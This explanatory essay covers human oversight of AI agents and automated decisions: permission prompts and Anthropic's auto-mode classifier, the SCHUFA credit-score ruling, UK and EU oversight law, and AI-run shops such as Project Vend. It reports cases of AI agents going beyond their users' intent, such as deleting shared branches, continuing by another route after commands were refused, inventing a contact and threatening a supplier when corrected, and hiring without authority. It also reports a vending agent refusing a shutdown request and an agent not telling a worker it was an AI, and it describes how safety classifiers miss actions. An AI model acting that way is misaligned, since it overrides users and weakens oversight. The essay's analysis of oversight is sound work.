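The gap doesn't prove that people ignore the prompts, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The careful clerk likewise approved every payment while the proposals were good. A plan leaves more to disagree about, and many people who use plan mode chose it because they wanted a say in the plan.

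Developers' own accounts, however, are evidence of inattention. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully. A fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

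Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be chance. Reviewing the code later won't reveal everything the agent did, because a command can delete a database or read a password without changing the finished program.

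Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The survey can't show that the knowledge made anyone careless, but it does suggest that warning people about incidents is a poor substitute for a better check.

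Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, and for these users automatic review introduced a check where there had been none.

### One dangerous command each

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

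The testers refused 143 of them (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
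| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. The testers would have added almost nothing because they caught only about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed. They caught about 15 per cent of those it would have blocked anyway.

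Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Even 5 per cent may overstate how well the tired testers spotted dangerous commands. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all prompts, for whatever reason. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, by the end of a long session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so it is unclear how much of the 5 per cent was judgement.

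These figures may not apply directly to working programmers. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the study couldn't show whether missing one would make a person look harder at the next. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes are harder to spot, because a command such as one that deletes old files can be fine or disastrous depending on whose files they are.

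Anthropic also sells the product, and it says that business customers' staff who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review, so it has reason to want the prompts gone. But the somewhat artificial setting can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 14 and 89 per cent. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

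A comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if harmful actions were just as common.

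### Fatigue and bias

Mitchell and colleagues describe two reasons why people approve things they should refuse. Approval fatigue builds up over a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even someone who is alert. They need different remedies, since a break helps with fatigue but may not reduce the bias.

The testers' results suggest that fatigue was the smaller part of the problem. It may explain the fall from 17 per cent to 5, but testers were already approving about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. They may have approved so many because of automation bias, because they didn't understand the commands, or because they didn't care what happened to a practice project. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

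Users of coding agents are especially exposed to both problems because they want the task finished but are also supposed to check the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people to make fewer decisions and making the remaining ones more meaningful. For instance, an agent could complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. For a risky step, the user might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

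They also suggest occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. An employer could do it every week and give people who miss the errors a rest or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

### What the second model sees

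The classifier is designed to avoid one source of automation bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an early version, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations. This excludes justifications that a tired person may find convincing, such as an agent's claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

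File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, because reading a file can't change anything and users can normally undo the edits. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. It then examines any flagged action again more slowly, which clears most false alarms. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the full process blocked 0.4 per cent.

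The automatic reviewer did worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, letting 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them at the time, so people do catch some real mistakes, but the collection can't show what share.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. An attentive user should be better at catching this kind of error, because they know best what they meant. Anthropic therefore calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully, and advises people to keep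 reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

### Refusing a command and rejecting a plan

A person or a classifier checking individual commands can block some of what the agent proposes, but even good checks don't change the overall direction of the agent's work.

Suppose the shop's owner asks Claude to make the website faster, and Claude plans to store a copy of every page and refresh the copies once a day. Every command this requires is harmless, so a perfect filter would pass them all, but the website would then show customers yesterday's prices. An owner who sees the plan can reject it and explain that prices must always be current, and Claude's later commands will follow a different plan. If the shop changed its prices only once a year, the same owner might approve. The owner is steering because the answer depends on what the plan would do to the shop. Someone who clicks "yes" to 97 per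 cent of prompts regardless would give the same answers in both cases.

Agents also tend to work around refused commands. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to evade the block. Users often want an agent to look for another way. But one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then found that it had stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. The second option would let people use a permission prompt to redirect the agent.

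Other evidence suggests that people put most of their effort into steering. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. These proportions are rough, because a model classified the decisions and counted small ones alongside large ones. When the developers in Wu and colleagues' study were asked why they intervened, 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51 per cent said that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

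The distinction doesn't exactly match the two kinds of prompt, though. A user may refuse a command because it shows that the agent has misunderstood the whole task, and that refusal can be the start of steering. A user may also approve a plan after skimming it, or reject one just because it is too long. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected the 39 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, though the plan may not be one.

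Good steering doesn't remove the need to check individual commands either. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same program. Claude deleted branches on the shared server, though the person may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The plan was sensible, and the harm came from one command. On this evidence, a machine checks commands better than a person who has already answered fifty prompts. The stronger reason to keep people involved is that they decide the direction of the work.

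### Being in a position to intervene

In February, before changing the default, Anthropic argued that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. It advised policymakers against requiring such approvals, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The experiment with the testers supports this advice. A rule requiring a click before every command would have required 1,053 clicks and stopped 143 dangerous commands.

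But people who no longer approve each step need some other way to know when to step in. Four in ten of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. Only a fifth of Wu and colleagues' developers recorded or audited their agents' actions, so most would struggle to reconstruct what had happened. These people have the power, and perhaps the knowledge, to stop the agent when necessary, but they are not ready to use them.

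Setting limits in advance requires attention only once, but in one study it stopped less overreach than approving each action or relying on an automated reviewer. Salerno and colleagues describe the study, by Yan, in which 113 people used one of these three methods to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until later in the day, when they were busier, and they then approved most of the overreach.

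The agent's own questions are more promising, because they bring the person in at a particular moment for a particular reason. Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In February Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Yet according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", unless the user's instructions rely on them. The new default removes many approval prompts, where people were poor at screening commands, but probably also some of the questions through which they steered the agent. Anthropic's figures on blocked commands can't be used to measure the harm from losing those questions, because an agent can misunderstand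 a task and get it wrong without running a dangerous command.

### What the person still has to know

How often an agent needs this help depends heavily on the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without help. The rest ended in failure or needed a person's help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. Researchers can therefore leave agents to monitor training and supervise them closely when they write that code.

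People who know their subject give Claude Code better help. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, novices reached a verified success, such as a program that passed its tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success in 15 per cent of them, and novices in only 4 per cent.

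This knowledge was mostly about the problem rather than programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can specify exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though this may be partly because they were more likely to confirm in writing that they had got what they wanted. So a person can steer a coding agent well without being able to write the code. But judging whether a shell command is safe requires technical knowledge, and the agent makes it easy to work without that knowledge.

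Mitchell and colleagues fear that both kinds of knowledge will fade with disuse. They extend Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which operators lose practice and are unprepared when the system fails, to AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They recommend that people regularly work without AI and that employers stop rewarding sheer volume of output.

Salerno and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often faster than the person can follow. This distinction is fair, but there is still little evidence of lasting harm to programmers. The closest study they cite, by Balepur and colleagues, found that students with coding agents did better on their initial task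 but understood the code less well. Because the study was of students, it does not show whether experts lose skills they already have.

Auto mode nevertheless contains a small example of Bainbridge's irony. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user who may not have reviewed a command for weeks then has to start again, in a session where the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions it judged too dangerous.

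## A credit score and the person who acts on it: tests of a human decision

Programmers who approve an agent's commands without reading them mostly put their own projects at risk, but when a bank employee follows a computer's output without checking it, the loan applicant bears the risk. The applicant also can't tell how carefully anyone reviewed the application. Courts and lawmakers have therefore had to work out how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human.

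### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

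Who made the decision mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA could argue that Article 22 didn't apply to it.

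OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the court had never interpreted Article 22 before. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges went through three conditions:

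1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the score met this condition.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases".

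The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. On this view, the decision had already been made when the lender received the score.

As with agency, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary, and the judges gave a practical reason for treating the score itself as the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have just prepared it and would owe OQ no explanation of its logic. The bank might owe her one but generally wouldn't have the information, so splitting the work between two companies could leave her without an explanation.

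The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. A company may make automated decisions of this kind if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores but not how they calculate them.

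### Two employees with nearly the same record

Because the judges treated the score as the decision, they never had to examine what anyone at the lender did with it. That matters because employees can act differently on the same scores. In an invented example, two bank employees, Adler and Brandt, each receive 100 applications with low scores. Four of each hundred scores are low only because the agency has recorded somebody else's debt. Adler refuses all 100 applications. Brandt checks the records, finds the four mistakes and grants those loans.

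Adler refuses 100 per cent of the applicants and Brandt 96 per cent, so both refuse "in almost all cases". Both banks appear to draw strongly on the score, though the judges set no percentage. Treating the banks alike is sensible for OQ's purposes, since an applicant at either one needs the agency's explanation to find a mistake. But the refusal rates are weak evidence of whether a person decided anything, and the banks differ only on the four mistaken scores.

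The ruling also makes the legal status of a score depend on how someone else uses it. If a third bank treated a low score only as a reason to invite the applicant for an interview, the same score might not count as a decision. SCHUFA would have to know how its clients use its scores to know which rules apply to it.

Cases are easier to decide when no employee was involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of just under €825 million against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 if they were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice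 and appealed against the fine.

The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Adler would meet that requirement if reviewing a decision meant only looking at it.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision has counted as solely automated since 5 February 2026 if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which cases qualify.

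It sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody takes it. Adler, who could have granted any of the 100 loans, would pass this test every time.

For everyone else, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has drafted a fuller test. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), lists five things the person involved should do or have. The table applies them to the two employees, assuming both banks allow staff to overrule a score.

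| What the ICO expects | Adler, who follows every score | Brandt, who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this affects the outcome | No, though the file arrives in time | Yes |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Has discretion and authority to change it | Yes | Yes |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Doubtful, because the weights are secret | Doubtful, for the same reason |
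| Takes the relevant data into account | No, only the score | Yes |

Adler has the same powers as Brandt, so he fails because of how he works. Brandt can notice a debt that belongs to someone else, but she has no way of knowing if the agency's formula gives too much weight to, say, a recent change of address. She can't fix this weakness, so an agency that keeps its formula secret makes it harder for its clients' staff to meet the test.

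The ICO gives examples of decisions with and without meaningful human involvement. A personnel manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. If a bank raises credit limits automatically, and someone looks at a case only if the customer objects, nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer finished before the bank considered this particular customer.

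By 2019 the ICO had already written that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not apply it routinely. The new version is still a consultation draft, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Many employers would probably fail the test as it stands. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that use automation in hiring. It found that many were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered, so the finding can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, although volunteers seem unlikely to be the worst offenders.

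The ICO's draft may work against its own purpose by asking for a person to apply the criteria to every decision. It rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement, and the right belongs to each applicant. But a recruiter with eight hours to review 960 applications would have 30 seconds for each, and evidence from coding agents suggests that people who approve one thing after another catch very little.

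British law instead lets an organisation automate most significant decisions, provided that it tells people about them and lets them make their case, contest the result and have a person intervene. If 48 of the 960 applicants objected, the same recruiter could spend ten minutes on each. The rules are stricter where a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

### What an overseer must be able to do

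The EU's AI Act starts from the system's design. Under Article 14, the makers of "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseer must be in a position to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
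- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

This describes the power and knowledge that oversight needs well. Readiness is harder to build into a product. Adler could have all five abilities and use none of them, and knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily help a person resist it. Article 14 also requires only measures in proportion to the risk, which leaves makers and users considerable discretion.

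The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The new start is December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the rules will apply to AI credit scoring from 2 December 2027, the date given in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The EU is also negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but these are not yet law, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes. For now, a European applicant in OQ's position has to rely mainly on Article 22.

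### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what such rules are meant to protect. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings. Many people proposed keeping a human in or on the loop. But *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that a person's presence doesn't guarantee they can do anything useful, especially if the system works much faster than they can.

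*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on a theory of free will, which holds roughly that people control their actions if what moves them to act responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this into two conditions for systems that contain machines, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people it should answer to. If those reasons change, the behaviour should change too. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that a causal link between person and machine isn't enough.

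For the bank, the system is the score together with the employee. One relevant reason is that nobody should lose a loan because of a stranger's debt. We can test whether the system tracks this reason by keeping the low score and changing only whose debt it is. The outcome changes when Brandt is the employee but not when Adler is, so the system at Adler's bank fails to track that reason even though a person signs every refusal.

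Adler's bank may still track its own interest in avoiding bad loans, because the score predicts those fairly well. So nobody can say whether the tracking condition is met until somebody establishes whose reasons count and which ones, as *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, points out. This makes tracking more demanding than the causal test for agents. A clerk who moves an office towards cheating because cheating pays would pass the causal test, but the office would not be tracking its customers' reasons.

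Tracing requires that at least one person who designs the system or works with it properly understand what it does and their own moral responsibility for it. This is difficult in a case like OQ's, where a bank employee and SCHUFA's statisticians may all act decently and still be unable to answer for the refusal. The employee can learn about the applicant but not about the weights, while the statisticians know the weights but never meet the applicant. SCHUFA also holds that the decision isn't theirs.

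A lending manager could fill the gap by studying how often the scores are wrong, setting the bank's policy accordingly and accepting responsibility for the results. That might satisfy tracing even if the manager never opened OQ's file, but the ICO wouldn't count the manager as involved in her case. Both views are defensible, because tracing identifies someone who can answer for the system as a whole, while the ICO's rule is meant to protect one applicant, and a manager who set the policy last year can't have known about the mistake in her record.

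### Green's objection

All these tests assume that a suitable person in a suitable position will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also argues that requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because it creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the harm.

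Suppose a city council would never allow software to refuse housing benefit by itself, but agrees to use it if an official must sign each refusal. If the official catches one in twenty of the software's errors, applicants are barely better off than with the software alone. They are much worse off than they would have been without the signature requirement, because the council would then have rejected the software.

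This is a strong objection to assuming that oversight works, and later experiments with coding agents support it. The best reply is that oversight can be tested, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) proposes to do for the duties in Article 14. A bank could plant wrong scores among the ordinary files, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing with AI agents' output, and count how many its staff correct and how many sound decisions they wrongly change. Adler would correct none of the planted scores, and a regulator could then refuse to treat his signature as a safeguard, even though he has a training certificate. Green wants public bodies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, so this reply accepts much of his case. However, neither Article 14 nor the British Act sets a pass mark for such a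 test.

His argument is also weaker against people who hear appeals than against people who review every decision. An applicant has a reason to look for mistakes and often has information that the software lacks, such as that a debt belongs to a cousin with the same name. The official only has to check a specific claim. But appeals don't help people who never learn why they lost or who can't wait for a ruling. OQ, for example, complained to the Hesse authority in October 2018, and the CJEU didn't rule until December 2023.

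### Who takes the blame

The person who signs may also have to take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". According to Elish, they shield the technology and the companies behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

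If Adler's bank wrongly refused hundreds of people, it could truthfully say that he had authority to overrule every score, even if his manager had given him only two minutes per file. He also has good reason to follow the score. If he lends despite a low score and the borrower defaults, he will be blamed for the loss, while hardly anyone will trace a wrong refusal back to him. Fear of blame can therefore produce the passivity that Green describes.

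Companies can pass responsibility down to other companies in the same way. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm.

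One answer to Elish is that the person at the end of the chain sometimes deserves blame. An employee who has enough time, the right information and real authority but ignores an obvious mistake is negligent, and excusing everyone who works with a machine would remove a reason to check its work. Elish's argument is about people who lack that control, so both positions can hold if somebody investigates how much control the employee had.

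The law can also place the consequences on companies rather than individual employees. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and the SCHUFA judgment placed duties on the agency that calculated the score. Neither decision prevents a company from punishing its employees. A bank that wanted Adler to work more like Brandt could ask him to record his reasons whenever he overruled a score, and judge the decision by what he knew at the time, even if the borrower later defaulted.

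## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper with human hands

At Adler's bank, software supplied a number and a person issued a refusal based on it. Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, left many more of the decisions to software. A Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. It chose what to sell, set the prices, and asked people to do the physical work.

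### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

*Project Vend*, Anthropic's first report, published in June 2025, quotes the model's instructions. Under these instructions, Claude, nicknamed "Claudius", owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude had no body, so people from Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine. They charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free.

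A typical order went roughly like this:

1. An Anthropic employee asked for a product on Slack, the office messaging system.
2. Claudius searched the web for suppliers and decided whether to stock it.
3. It wrote to a wholesaler. Andon Labs secretly played this part, and the email tool couldn't send real emails.
4. It asked Andon Labs to put the goods in the fridge.
5. It set the price on the iPad where customers paid, and kept notes on its stock and cash because it couldn't hold the shop's whole history in memory.

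Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount even though they were nearly all of its customers, announced that it would stop, and started again within days. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke. Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

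### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the shop expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Newer Claude models ran it, with customer-tracking software, a web browser, and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

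It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software, because customers had also begun to tire of haggling. When Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop, they persuaded the AI to give stock away. The reporters' shop ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

### Hands, customers and owners

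People affected the shop through several channels, and each gave them a different role.

| Channel | What the person does | Role | What happens if the person says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking request | Puts goods where Claudius wants them | Component | The shelf stays empty until somebody else fills it |
| Purchase check | Approves or refuses an order | Overseer, if able to judge the order | Claudius can't buy the goods |
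| Customer chat | Asks, bargains and plays tricks | Customer with aims of their own | Claudius loses a sale |
| Instructions and access | Rewrites the rules, removes tools or ends the trial | Overseer | The shop changes or closes |

The restocker and the person who checks purchases are both in the loop, but only the checker's job is to judge Claudius's decisions.

One person can use more than one of these channels. Suppose an Andon Labs employee fills the fridge at Claudius's request, then sees from the accounts that discounts are ruining the shop and removes the discount tool later that day. The employee is a component when filling the fridge and an overseer when removing the tool, so the two terms describe roles rather than people. Andon Labs as a company held both roles, because it hired out its labour to Claudius and also rebuilt Claudius's tools.

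Claudius can confuse the roles when a message arrives through the wrong channel. In the first phase, it invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Andon Labs helped to run the experiment, but Claudius treated the correction as a complaint from a supplier.

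In the second phase, staff persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won a vote on a name for the AI chief executive. Claudius then announced that Mihir, a customer, was now the actual head of the business, and the people running the experiment had to take control back.

The same gullibility sometimes helped. Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, but they cancelled when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The employee had no formal power, but the warning worked because the models tended to believe what people told them, which was also how customers got their discounts.

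A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, was harder to persuade. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter from a hotel, then refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The second refusal was reasonable, because a shopkeeper that closed whenever a customer told it to would be useless. Refusing the same order from Andon Labs would be far more worrying.

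### An AI with a payroll

During the second phase, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire people.

Andon Labs then gave other agents that ability. Its office agent, Bengt, had to get a gym assembled and found a worker online. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's own account, says that Bengt gave instructions by phone, watched through a camera and paid ten times the minimum wage. Bengt didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching, though the worker had guessed from its voice that it was an AI.

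In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer.

In August Luna became known as the first AI manager to fire someone, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, and that Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Because they had raised the issue and could have rejected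 the recommendation, they shaped the decision at least as much as Luna did. Andon Labs' profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". That may be true when someone is clicking through permission prompts, but here the company relied on people to protect its staff.

When two people visited Andon Market in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. This reversed the usual arrangement, since a person couldn't proceed until the AI acted.

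Staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had more influence. The café's manager, an agent called Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, adds that the staff put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

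Neither business is a commercial success. Andon Market had not made a profit by August, and in May the café had under $5,000 of its budget left after sales of about $5,700, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports. Still, RetailWire reports that the founders expect software to replace the managers of manual workers before it replaces the workers, because robots are improving more slowly. If they are right, manual workers will be the last people left in some hybrids.

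### RentAHuman

Anyone's AI agent can now try to hire people through RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. Agents can search for workers, post tasks and pay through an account that holds the money until the job is done. The site suggests jobs such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

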